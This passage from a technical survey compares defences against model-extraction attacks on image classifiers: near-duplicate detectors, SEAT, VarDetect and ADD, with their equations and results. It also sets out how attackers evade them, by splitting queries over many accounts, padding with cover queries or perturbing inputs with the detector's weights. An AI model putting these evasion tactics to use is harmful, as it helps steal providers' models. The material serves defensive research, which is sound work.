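| Pixel scale | 504 | 88 | 51 | 292 |
| Contrast | 375 | 85 | 51 | 225 |
| Auto-encoder | 97 | 12 | 138 | 1,117 |

The trained encoder raised four to eight times as many alarms as pixel distance, except for milder alterations, where it had no advantage because the pixel threshold was already loose enough to catch them. The encoder reliably detected changes in brightness, scale and contrast, but it had trained on exactly these alterations. The auto-encoder's alterations were new to it, and they let the attacker send almost three times as many queries per account. Attacks using them also succeeded more often, in 76 percent of attempts against 37 to 43 percent for the other alterations.

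The auto-encoder had learned only to evade detection by pixel distance, so an attacker who could train against the encoder would presumably do better. Chen and colleagues rely on keeping the encoder secret to prevent this. The attacker never sees an embedding and learns about the encoder only from which accounts the provider cancels. Chen and colleagues estimate that this reveals at most 5.6 bits per account.

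### SEAT and adversarial training

Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), in *SEAT*, carried the idea over to model extraction. (Wagner worked on both papers, but the two Chens are different people.) The name is short for Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training, and the training is what the encoder gains over its predecessor. Instead of choosing alterations from a fixed list, adversarial training looks for the alteration that fools the current encoder most. Applied to the contrastive loss, it has the form

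$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_\theta(x_i)-E_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big\|^2+\max\!\big(0,\;m^2-\|E_\theta(x_j)-E_\theta(x_n)\|^2\big)\Big],$$

where $E_\theta$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$ and $\delta$ is a change to the image no larger than $\varepsilon$. Each training step has two halves. The first searches for the small change that moves an image's embedding furthest, and the second adjusts the weights so that this change moves it less. Chen and colleagues had suggested something similar as future work, training the encoder and the disguising auto-encoder against each other. The protection extends only to the kind of change that the search covers. A limit on pixel changes says little about an attacker who repaints the background or crops the picture heavily.

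The detector then works through an account's queries:

1. It embeds each query with the trained encoder.
2. It counts the pairs of queries in the account that are closer together than a cutoff, the similar pairs.
3. It cancels the account if there are too many of them.
4. The attacker has to open another account to continue, so the cost of an attack is the number of accounts that it uses up before the copy is finished.

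Counting similar pairs makes repetition stand out. Suppose an attacker sends 50 slightly altered versions of each of 20 photographs, 1,000 queries in all. Each photograph yields 1,225 similar pairs, so the account has 24,500. If two unrelated images from an honest account have a one-in-a-million chance of falling within the cutoff, an honest account with 1,000 queries has about 0.5 similar pairs on average.

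The attacker can evade detection by spreading the versions over several accounts. With ten accounts, each holding five versions of every photograph, an account has 200 similar pairs, and with 50 accounts it has none. To evade detection completely, the attacker therefore needs as many accounts as there are versions of one photograph. The provider can respond by pooling accounts, which brings the pairs back together. However, the number of accidental pairs grows with the square of the traffic. At the same one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 honest queries contain about 50 similar pairs and 100,000 contain about 5,000. A fixed limit on the number of similar pairs therefore can't work for both small and large clients, but a limit on the share of pairs that are similar could.

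Liu and colleagues, who compare SEAT with later detectors, report that it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.05 percent of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and that adaptive attackers need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to get around it. Counting false alarms by account is an improvement over the 2019 threshold, which allowed false alarms on 0.1 percent of queries. At that rate, a single honest client who sent all 50,000 training images could have set off as many as 50 alarms.

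The defence raises the number of accounts an extraction attacker needs from one to only between four and sixteen, whereas the best-disguised search for an adversarial example needed 97. Extraction takes fewer accounts because the attacker can learn from any image, while someone seeking an adversarial version of a particular image must keep returning to it. Sixteen accounts might deter a lone attacker who has to show a credit card for each, but not an organisation that can open thousands, as in the campaigns against Anthropic.

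### Attacks that repeat themselves and attacks that don't

In *FDINet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a version of SEAT against six extraction attacks while evaluating their own detector. The table shows the kind of query each attack sends, the percentage of attack batches of 500 queries that SEAT caught on four tasks, and the percentage of benign batches it flagged.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces | Skin lesions |
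|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBA | altered copies | 91 | 74 | 89 | 69 |
| T-RND | altered copies | 90 | 77 | 79 | 73 |
| Knockoff | photographs | 55 | 65 | 0 | 62 |
| ActiveThief | photographs | 45 | 55 | 0 | 63 |
| DFME | generated | 75 | 89 | 79 | 81 |
| DaST | generated | 77 | 85 | 90 | 87 |
| Benign traffic | | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Like altered copies, generated images often include near-duplicates. A generator network tends to produce runs of similar images, and one that learns from the target's outputs may need to send slightly shifted versions of an image to measure how the output changes. Photographs need not include near-duplicates, and on the face task the detector missed every batch of them. It caught about half of them on the other tasks, for reasons that are less clear. The encoder in this test was the protected model with some further training, so it may still have placed images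 of the same class close together and counted them as similar.

The figures are therefore a better guide to pair counting in general than to Zhang and colleagues' encoder. They also depend on the number of queries. In batches of 50 queries, the detector caught fewer than 20 percent of attacks, except for generated traffic signs, where it caught 34 and 43 percent.

Photographs are the hardest queries to catch and among the most useful to an attacker. Yao and colleagues measured how often the correct class was among a copied model's top three guesses. On CIFAR-10, the attacks that used altered copies as queries scored 55 and 63 percent, and those that used photographs scored 97 and 95 percent. So the near-duplicate test did best against attacks that produced less accurate models. DFME is the main exception. It scored 97 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93 percent on traffic signs, and the detector caught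 75 and 89 percent of its batches on those tasks.

Similar pairs are an even less certain sign of extraction in text. An extractor can ask thousands of questions on different subjects, and Liu and colleagues found that extraction traffic could contain either fewer or more similar pairs than honest traffic.

### Honest clients who repeat themselves

Plenty of legitimate software sends near-duplicates. A car that sent video to a traffic-sign classifier at 30 frames a second would submit 50 nearly identical pictures in under two seconds, enough to set off the 2019 detector. A company may put every request to a language model into the same long template and change only a name and an order number. A program whose connection fails resends its last query, and a developer's automated tests may send the same hundred queries every night.

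A false alarm rate measured on a shuffled image collection would miss these problems, because shuffling and selection remove the sequences that cause them. A provider should calibrate the cutoff on the complete streams of real clients, including those with cameras and templates. The detector can ignore exact repeats when the target always gives the same answer to the same query, because the attacker learns nothing new from them. This doesn't work for a language model that samples its answers, since every repeat yields another training example. For templates, the provider can embed only the part that changes. Video is harder, because the small differences between frames look much like the alterations an attacker makes, and an attacker could exploit an exemption for cameras.

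The nearest-neighbour rule may also wrongly flag heavy users, because the more queries a history contains, the closer the 50 nearest ones are likely to be, even if all of them are unrelated. A client at the rate limit would accumulate 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, over 200 times as many as the stream used to set the threshold. The provider should therefore calibrate the threshold on histories as long as those of its largest clients.

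### What the statistic leaves out

A near-duplicate detector uses benign data to train the encoder and set the cutoffs, but it never compares a client's queries with a benign reference set. If we replace the Gaussian kernel in the unbiased MMD estimator with a function that equals 1 for pairs closer than the cutoff and 0 for all others, the term for pairs within the window becomes the share of similar pairs. The detector keeps this term and drops the other two, which involve the reference set.

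Measuring the share of similar pairs has an advantage for honest clients whose subjects are unusual. If a hospital starts sending medical photographs to a general image classifier, its queries move away from the reference set and MMD rises, but the share of similar pairs need not change. The old cutoff can also remain valid when customers' interests drift, as long as they repeat themselves no more than before.

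Cover queries dilute the signal that MMD measures, but they are less effective against the nearest-neighbour rule because a query's nearest neighbours stay the same however many unrelated queries surround them. An attacker who keeps altering one image reaches the 50 neighbours after about 51 attack queries, whether these make up all of the account's traffic or 1 percent of it. Cover queries help only if the history has a fixed length and they push the old attack queries out. Chen and colleagues calculate that with a history of 10,000 queries and Google's prices at the time, this would have raised the cost of one adversarial image from about 20 dollars to about 1,500. Cover queries work better against a limit on the share of similar pairs. If 10 percent of an account's queries serve the attack, only about 1 percent of its pairs consist of two attack queries.

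However, the detector is not fully independent of the benign distribution, because the encoder learned its distances from particular images. An encoder trained only on small photographs of animals and vehicles may place all X-rays close together. The hospital's account would then appear full of near-duplicates, although every picture shows a different patient. Before relying on the detector for a new kind of traffic, the provider can check for this problem by embedding a sample of clearly distinct queries of that kind and counting how many pairs fall within the cutoff.

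## Training a variational autoencoder against artificial outliers

Counting near-duplicates does little against an attacker who sends thousands of unrelated web photographs. To catch that attacker, a detector has to judge what the pictures show. Its encoder should place the protected classifier's normal inputs in one region and everything else in another, but the defender has examples only of the normal inputs. For VarDetect, published in 2021, Pal and colleagues created artificial outliers by mixing random noise into the classifier's training images. They then trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) to separate the noisy images from the clean ones.

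### Two target regions for the codes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder instead returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting normal distribution.

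Training penalises two things. One is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version. The other is the gap between the image's code distribution and a target distribution that the designer fixes beforehand. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this gap and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a target with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate $j$, it is

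$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_j\Big[(\mu_j-m_j)^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\Big],$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the encoder's outputs for the image. If the target mean is 0, an image with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ everywhere costs nothing, and moving one of its means to 2 costs 2. The two penalties work against each other. The KL term alone would give every image the same code distribution, and the decoder could then not tell a stop sign from a speed limit.

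A VAE trained only on traffic signs would gather the signs' codes around the target, but the encoder might place a photograph of a dog in the same region because its training didn't include other pictures. Related models do make this mistake. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to estimate how probable an image is. Given a random photograph of a house number and a random CIFAR-10 image, the network rated the house number as less probable only 16 percent of the time.

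Pal and colleagues therefore added a second target, for outliers. With $D_C$ for the confidential training images and $D_O$ for the artificial outliers, the loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_C}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_O}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(5\cdot\mathbf 1,I)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2,$$

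where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The code has 32 coordinates. Its target mean is 0 in every coordinate for training images and 5 in every coordinate for outliers, so the two centres lie $5\sqrt{32}\approx28$ apart, while a typical draw from either target lies less than 6 from its own centre. A training image whose mean code sat on the outlier centre would cost at least 400.

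The VAE distinguishes only training images from outliers and ignores the classes of the protected task, so the defender needs images but no labels. The decoder is needed only during training, when the reconstruction penalty pushes the encoder to record what an image shows. Without that penalty, the encoder could satisfy both KL terms by measuring only the amount of noise.

### Making outliers out of noise

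Pal and colleagues built each outlier from one training image $x$:

$$x_O=\mathrm{clip}\big(\tau x+(1-\tau)\,n,\;0,\;1\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(\nu,1),\qquad \nu\sim U(0,1).$$

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every pixel of $n$ is a separate random draw, but all pixels in one image share the average brightness $\nu$ and the mixing weight $\tau$. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is so strong on this scale that about 62 percent of the pixels in a pure noise image centred on mid-grey end up completely black or white. With $\tau=0.9$, the original picture remains easy to recognise under the grain.

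Pal and colleagues decided against training on adversarial examples, even though some extraction attacks send them, because earlier work had found detectors trained that way easy to fool. They also did not want to tailor the encoder to one of the attacks in their own test.

Research on detecting single outlying images suggests that noise may be a poor choice. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with noisy copies of its training images as outliers. It quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before, whereas real, varied images helped a great deal. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors that treat one class of a dataset as normal and the others as outliers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, the AUROC was 62.7 with Gaussian noise as the training outliers and 93.0 with web photographs. Averaged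 over six datasets, noise gave 54.8, hardly better than guessing. *RODEO* used pure noise instead of blends and trained its classifier adversarially, so these figures do not transfer directly to VarDetect.

A simple model in the same paper helps to explain the result. In it, normal images scatter around the point 0 and training outliers scatter around a point at distance 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway, at distance 5. Attack images centred at distance 4 in the same direction then fall on the normal side 84 percent of the time, and attack images in the opposite direction almost always do. Training outliers should therefore lie close to the normal data and surround it on all sides. Blending can produce outliers close to the normal data, because a $\tau$ near 1 leaves an image almost clean. These outliers do not surround the normal data,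 however, since every blend differs from it by being noisier, while a sharp photograph of a dog differs in another way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also reports that the features separating normal data from one set of outliers often fail on another.

VarDetect worked better in its own tests than these findings suggest. When Pal and colleagues plotted the codes for the Fashion-MNIST model, all three kinds of attack query, including web photographs, lay towards the outlier region. It probably helped that the protected tasks involved plain images (clothes on a black background, cropped traffic signs and house numbers), next to which the busy texture of a photograph may look somewhat like noise. Hendrycks and colleagues limit their negative finding to complex training images. It probably also helped that the detector pools 100 queries, so the codes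 of photographs only have to shift on average, while the other two studies scored images one at a time.

The first of these circumstances would not hold for a classifier of general photographs. To check in advance whether a larger window would help, a builder can run a few hundred photographs of unrelated subjects through the trained encoder. If their codes fall among those of the training images, a larger window will help little.

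### Checking a client's last hundred queries

Once training is complete, the detector runs as follows:

1. The provider passes all training images through the encoder and stores the mean code $\mu(x)$ of each one. These codes are the benign reference set.
2. For every client, the provider keeps a queue with the codes of the 100 most recent queries. The first check takes place when the queue is full. After that, each new query pushes out the oldest and triggers another check.
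3. In each check, the detector computes the plain MMD on 100 draws of 20 codes from each side, with Gaussian kernels of bandwidths 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 added together, and averages the results.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the detector raises an alarm.

The scale of $\delta$ depends on the positions and spreads of the two targets. If all of a client's codes sat exactly on the outlier centre and all reference codes on the benign centre, the MMD would be about 3.0. If both groups were as spread out as their targets, it would be about 2.2. Honest clients score above zero because the plain MMD estimate is biased upwards for small samples.

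The reference set holds the encoder's means rather than random draws from the code distributions. Random draws would spread roughly like the standard normal target, and at that spread a threshold of 0.25 would flag nearly every honest client, as calculated earlier. The means cluster more tightly, so the published threshold can work.

### Which clients set off the alarm

Pal and colleagues protected three image classifiers, one each for Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs, and Street View House Numbers (colour photographs of digits). In their first experiment, they trained each classifier and its VAE on half of the classes. This let them simulate honest clients, some sending test images of the classes used in training and others sending images of the remaining classes, such as traffic signs the model had never seen. The attackers sent random pixels, perturbed copies of a few real images, or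 web photographs from ImageNet.

The table shows the highest threshold at which each client set off an alarm. The thresholds tested were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Client | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, classes used in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, unseen classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attacker, web photographs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker, perturbed copies | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
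| Attacker, random pixels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the detector admits honest clients who stay within the known classes, but on two of the three tasks it flags those who send inputs from new classes. Unseen digits pass even at this threshold, perhaps because they share strokes and backgrounds with the digits in the training set. At 0.5, all honest clients pass and the detector still catches all three attacks. Pal and colleagues write that any threshold of 0.5 or more achieves this, but in their own results the attacker with web photographs gets through on traffic signs and house numbers at 1.0. Of the six thresholds, only 0.5 works on all three tasks.

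A defender could arrive at the threshold of 0.5 without any attack data by repeating the experiment. They would train a second VAE on half of the classes, measure how high clients with the other half score, and set the threshold slightly above that. The result depends on how new the held-out classes are. Holding out five of ten garment classes shows how customers score when they send a different garment, but gives little information about customers who start sending photographs of furniture.

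Each entry in the table is a single yes or no for one test-set stream, so it gives no false alarm rate. The streams are also easier for the detector than real traffic, because a test set contains the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training data, whereas a shoe shop would send Fashion-MNIST's classifier almost only shoes. Every query after the hundredth triggers a check, so a client who sends 10,000 queries has 9,900 chances to cross the threshold by accident.

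### How good the stolen copies were

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues trained on all classes and used VarDetect to block attackers automatically once they crossed the threshold. Blocked attackers trained a copy on the answers they had already received, while attackers who faced no defence had 100,000 queries. The table gives the copy's accuracy in percent, without the defence and then with it.

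| Task | Random pixels | Perturbed copies | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.3 → 7.6 | 84.7 → 75.5 | 80.8 → 12.2 |
| Traffic signs | 69.1 → 5.2 | 90.4 → 54.1 | 84.5 → 6.7 |
| House numbers | 50.7 → 14.6 | 71.1 → 41.4 | 82.5 → 15.7 |

The undefended figures for web photographs come from the appendix. The main text lists 81.1, 94.0 and 92.6 percent, which look like a copying error because they match the appendix's results for a different measure, the success of adversarial examples.

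Blocking defeats the attacks that use web photographs. With blocking, the copied model does little better on Fashion-MNIST than guessing among ten classes. This is VarDetect's most useful result, because the near-duplicate detectors were weakest against these attacks.

The defence is weakest against attackers who query with perturbed copies of real images. On Fashion-MNIST, the blocked attacker obtains a copy of the model with 75.5 percent accuracy, against 84.7 percent without the defence. An attacker who planned to stop at 10,000 queries would have reached 80.9 percent, so the block lowers that attacker's accuracy by only about five points. This is probably because the attacker starts with real images of the right kind, which the detector is not trained to reject, and on an easy task a modest number of labelled real images is enough to train a decent classifier. On the two harder tasks,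 the block lowers the same attacker's accuracy by 30 points or more.

The same pattern holds for all twelve attacks, of which two use synthetic images, five use perturbed copies and five use web photographs. With the defence on, all the synthetic and photographic attacks end below 16 percent accuracy. The perturbation attacks still reach 74 to 77 percent on Fashion-MNIST, 54 to 60 percent on traffic signs, and 36 to 43 percent on house numbers.

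It is unclear which threshold produced these numbers. The text gives 0.25, in both the main part and the appendix, but the captions of the appendix tables with the same results give 0.5. The difference matters because a threshold of 0.25 locks out honest customers with new classes on two of the three tasks, while 0.5 does not. It is safer to assume that the accuracy figures are for the stricter setting, 0.25, and that protection at 0.5 may be weaker.

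Attackers can also use a copy to design adversarial examples to try on the original. Blocking reduced the success of these attacks less than it reduced the copy's accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy made from web photographs was only 12 percent accurate after blocking, yet 56 percent of the adversarial examples designed on it fooled the protected model, compared with 81 percent without blocking. Random changes of the same size might also fool the model fairly often, so part of the 56 percent may not be due to the copy. For one perturbation attack on house numbers, the rate rose from 40 to 50 percent with blocking. The detector is therefore less useful to a provider who mainly fears adversarial examples than to one who fears a competitor.

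### Attackers who know about the detector

Pal and colleagues ran two tests with attackers who adapt to the defence. In the first, attackers mixed benign queries into their traffic. When attack queries made up 5 percent of that traffic, the attackers stayed below the 0.25 threshold on Fashion-MNIST. At 15 percent, the detector caught every attacker on all three tasks except the one who sent web photographs to the traffic-sign model, whom it caught at 25 percent.

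These outcomes are consistent with how MMD responds to dilution, since the distance before squaring shrinks in proportion to the attacker fraction. On traffic signs, undiluted web photographs scored between 0.5 and 1, so at 15 percent the attack contributes at most 0.15. On Fashion-MNIST, the same photographs scored above 1.5, so the attack contributes at least 0.22, and the upward bias supplies the rest of the distance needed to reach the threshold. The appendix again differs from the main text, giving a threshold of 0.5 for the diluted attacks instead of 0.25. Detection at 15 percent would hardly be possible with a threshold of 0.5, so 0.25 is more plausible.

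In the second test, the attacker knew the encoder's weights and altered the queries to make their codes look benign. No attempt succeeded, but this is weak evidence that the detector resists such attacks, because the update rule printed in the paper increases the distance to the benign centre, which the attacker wants to reduce. If the experiment ran the rule as printed, the changes made the queries look less benign. Pal and colleagues released their code, so readers who want to rely on this test can check which rule it used.

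In related work, Mirzaei and colleagues attacked five published outlier detectors with small pixel changes chosen with full knowledge of the detector. The detectors' average AUROCs were between 80 and 90 before the attack and below 4 afterwards, meaning they nearly always ranked outliers as more normal than the normal images. VarDetect's training includes random noise but no search for the most damaging change, so it would be prudent to assume that an attacker with the weights can evade it, and to keep the encoder secret.

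An attacker who opens many accounts doesn't need the weights to evade the detector, because it performs no check until a client's queue of 100 queries is full. With 100 accounts, the attacker can collect 10,000 answers unchecked. In Pal and colleagues' undefended runs, copies trained on 10,000 web photographs reached 72 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 56 percent on traffic signs and 68 percent on house numbers. A shorter queue would reduce the number of unchecked queries, but it would also increase the variation among honest clients.

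Gupta (2020), a co-author of the VarDetect paper, had addressed this problem in a master's thesis on VarDefend, a forerunner of VarDetect. One version of VarDefend monitors each client's query history with MMD, as VarDetect does. The other applies an outlier test to the code of each query separately, so the number of accounts an attacker uses makes no difference. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, this second version rejected more than 98 percent of each kind of attack query and only about 0.05 percent of benign queries. Those are strong figures for single queries, but both datasets contain very simple images, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on colour photographs.

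*FlowGuard* (2026) follows the same per-query approach with a newer type of generative model. It estimates how probable each query is under the benign distribution and flags improbable ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 96.5 and 100 percent of queries that attackers had generated without real data, even when the attack came from 100 clients, where PRADA's detection rate fell to zero. The evaluation does not cover attackers who send real photographs. These would be a hard test, because the network trained on CIFAR-10 often rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images.

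### When honest newcomers look like outliers

Customers will eventually send pictures that differ from the training data for innocent reasons. For example, a city may put up a new sign for scooter lanes, and cars that use the traffic-sign classifier will begin to photograph it. The VAE was trained only on pictures that belong to one of two target regions, so the code of a scooter sign may fall anywhere between them.

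A provider can track this movement with one number per query: the average of the 32 coordinates of $\mu(x)$, divided by 5. This number is 0 at the benign centre and 1 at the outlier centre, and it should stay near 0 for established customers. If its average for a group of customers rises week by week, the encoder is mapping their queries closer to the outlier region.

A small shift in a client's codes can raise the MMD substantially. If the codes move a tenth of the way to the outlier centre, and benign codes spread as widely as their target distribution, the MMD is about 0.43 even without the upward bias, which is well above 0.25 and close to 0.5. The same shift produces a larger value if benign codes cluster more tightly, as the stored means do. If the training images haven't changed, the provider will see the MMD rise before alarms increase, because clients who send only a few of the new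 pictures stay below the threshold at first.

Alarms on honest queries will concentrate on new classes. The protected model has no label for a scooter sign, for example, so it returns an existing one, perhaps the label for a bicycle crossing. If the provider sorts flagged queries by returned label, honest queries from new classes should fall mostly under one or two labels. An attacker who wants a complete copy needs examples of every class, so their queries will usually cover many labels. This is only a rough guide, since an attacker may want to copy just part of what the model can do.

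The first response, raising the threshold, works only while newcomers score lower than attackers. The margin is narrow on traffic signs, where clients with unseen signs scored between 0.25 and 0.5 and web photographs between 0.5 and 1. New signs that looked slightly stranger than the held-out ones could score as high as the photographs, and then no threshold would separate them. Pal and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the VAE with samples from clients the security team has cleared.

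GuardNet, a later detector described in *Making models more secure* (2024), adapts its decision threshold to reduce false alarms. It passes queries through a VAE's encoder and decoder and measures the distance between the original and reconstructed queries. A larger distance means the queries are further from the data the VAE was trained on, and GuardNet adjusts its threshold accordingly. But an attacker's photographs also reconstruct badly. GuardNet can still loosen its threshold somewhat because it also uses the distances between samples and how close queries lie to the borders between classes. VarDetect uses only the position of the codes, so if it loosened its threshold for unfamiliar queries, it would loosen it for attackers too.

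## Using the protected model's own features

VarDetect needs a second network, trained on artificial outliers that may not resemble future attacks. A provider can avoid training one because a classifier already contains an encoder. Its earlier layers turn an image into a vector of features, and its last layer turns that vector into class probabilities. The model computes these features anyway to answer the query, so the detector only has to store them.

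A commercial classifier has usually learned to give an image the same label whatever its background or resolution. Mei and colleagues therefore expect the classifier's features to change little when an honest client's images differ from the training data in these ways. But training rewards only features that distinguish the classifier's own classes, so an image that belongs to none of them may still get features typical of one.

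### Comparing an account with each class

Mei and colleagues call their detector Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD). It works as follows:

1. Before launch, the provider passes the training images through the model. For each class $c$, it stores the mean feature vector $\mu^r_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma^r_c$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
2. For each account, the provider keeps a sliding window with the features of the latest $N$ queries.
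3. The detector sorts the window's queries by the class that the model predicted for them and computes the mean $\mu^a_c$ and covariance $\Sigma^a_c$ of each group.
4. It measures the distance $d_c$ between each group and the stored summary of the same class.
5. It adds up the distances, weighting each by the group's share of the window, and flags the account if the sum exceeds a threshold.

For the fourth step, Mei and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve's counterpart in many dimensions. The distance is the squared Fréchet distance. For two normal distributions, it equals the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one to obtain the other:

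$$d_c=\|\mu^r_c-\mu^a_c\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma^r_c+\Sigma^a_c-2\big(\Sigma^r_c\Sigma^a_c\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

The first term measures how far the account's average lies from the class average, and the second how much the spread differs. With a single feature, the formula becomes $(\mu^r-\mu^a)^2+(\sigma^r-\sigma^a)^2$. If a class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an account's queries in that class have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the distance is 4.25. With $n_c$ queries in class $c$, the account's score is

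$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,d_c.$$

In short windows, the covariance contributes little. Eight queries drawn uniformly at random from ten classes typically fall into five or six of them, so most groups hold one or two queries. A single query has no spread, and if its covariance is set to zero, $d_c$ reduces to the squared distance from the class mean plus a constant. The score is then little more than an average of per-query distances.

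ADD increases the response time by less than 5 milliseconds per query. A window of 64 feature vectors with 256 numbers each takes up 64 kilobytes, so one gigabyte holds the windows of 16,384 accounts. The class summaries also take little memory, since a hundred 256-by-256 covariance matrices would need about 26 megabytes.

A new account has no history, so the provider first fills its window with random training images. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, explains that this protects honest clients at the start. It also shields an attacker's first queries until 64 of them have replaced the training images. Mei and colleagues estimate that a good copy takes 6 million queries with web photographs or 20 million with generated images, so an attacker would need thousands of accounts. However, their own attack on the CIFAR-10 model uses a collection of only 50,000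 photographs. About 800 accounts could send each photograph once without any account replacing all the training images in its window.

### Tests with ordinary and unusual honest clients

Mei and colleagues first drew honest queries from the training dataset's own test set. They then made the task harder by drawing them from another dataset, sometimes restricted to a few classes. For a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), the honest clients sent digits from USPS. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they sent photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The attackers sent images from a different dataset throughout.

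The table shows the percentage of attack traffic each detector let through. The single-image detector uses the energy score, a standard out-of-distribution measure based on the classifier's outputs.

| Protected classifier | Honest queries | Attack queries | Single-image score | ADD | ADD's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 91.8 | 0 | 8 |
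| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Flower-17 | Flower-17 | Indoor scenes | 63.5 | 0 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 65.2 | 11.1 | 256 |
| MNIST | USPS, 10 digits | Fashion-MNIST | 53.1 | 8.0 | 16 |
| MNIST | USPS, 7 digits | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 12.5 | 16 |
| MNIST | USPS, 3 digits | Fashion-MNIST | 53.7 | 14.5 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, 9 classes | CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 1.1 | 16 |
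| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, 7 classes | CIFAR-100 | 58.5 | 1.4 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 16 |

Mei and colleagues label these figures "FPR@TPR95", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 percent, with benign traffic as the positive class. The 11.1 in the CIFAR-100 row therefore means a detection rate of 88.9 percent at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

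A false alarm rate of 5 percent is far too high for a service with few attackers, and the table gives no detection rates at lower false alarm rates. The tests in the lower rows also favour the detector more than they appear to, because each row's threshold is set to accept 95 percent of that row's honest traffic. A provider who set the threshold on MNIST images and then gained a customer with USPS digits would refuse more than 5 percent of that customer's windows if those windows scored higher than MNIST ones.

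Mei and colleagues also ran the full defence with the threshold they recommend for deployment and windows of 64 queries, or 256 for CIFAR-100. Flagged accounts received random labels, and the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy made from photographs fell from 87.1 to 10.3 percent. The protected models lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on their own test sets. Those test sets contain no USPS or STL-10 images, so the loss does not show how many honest customers with unusual queries the defence would have hurt.

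Pooling an account's queries does not by itself explain the results. PRADA also pools them, but it let through 95.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 images sent to the CIFAR-10 model. PRADA tests the distances between queries, and photographs from a single collection can pass that test as easily as legitimate queries.

The hardest case was the CIFAR-100 model, where a window of 256 queries covers about 92 of the 100 classes, with fewer than three queries per class on average. The longer version of the paper adds an adjustment that corrects features for a general shift in benign queries before measuring distances. With a window of only 32 queries, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from about 93.5 to over 99. It also slightly increased the loss in the protected model's accuracy, to 0.37 points for CIFAR-100 and 0.28 for MNIST.

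### Why one reference distribution is not enough

Mei and colleagues compared ADD with two simpler versions. One ignores classes and measures a single Fréchet distance between the whole window and the whole training set. It performed poorly when honest clients sent images of only a few classes.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one feature and two equally common classes, whose feature values have means of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1 each. Across both classes, the training data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16. An honest client sends only images of the class at 3. An attacker sends images that belong to neither class. Half of them have feature values around −1.5 and half around 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each half.

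| Client | Single distance to all training data | Class-by-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one class | 13.7 | 0 |
| Attacker | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An honest client whose queries all come from one class looks much more suspicious than the attacker when the detector compares queries with all the training data, because one class has a different average and spread from the full set. No threshold on this score can catch the attacker and admit the client. If the detector compares queries only with training images of their own class, it no longer matters that the client's queries don't cover every class.

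The other simplified version keeps the classes but weights them equally, and it also did worse than ADD, probably because of classes with very few queries. The squared distance between the average of $n_c$ benign queries and the true class mean is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c)/n_c$ on average, so a class with one query produces a large distance by chance alone. For example, a benign client might send 64 images, of which the model assigns 20 to each of three classes and one to each of four others. If all classes have the same spread, chance adds $7/64\approx0.11$ times $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ to the weighted score but 4.15 times $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ to the unweighted one, almost all of it from the four classes with one image.

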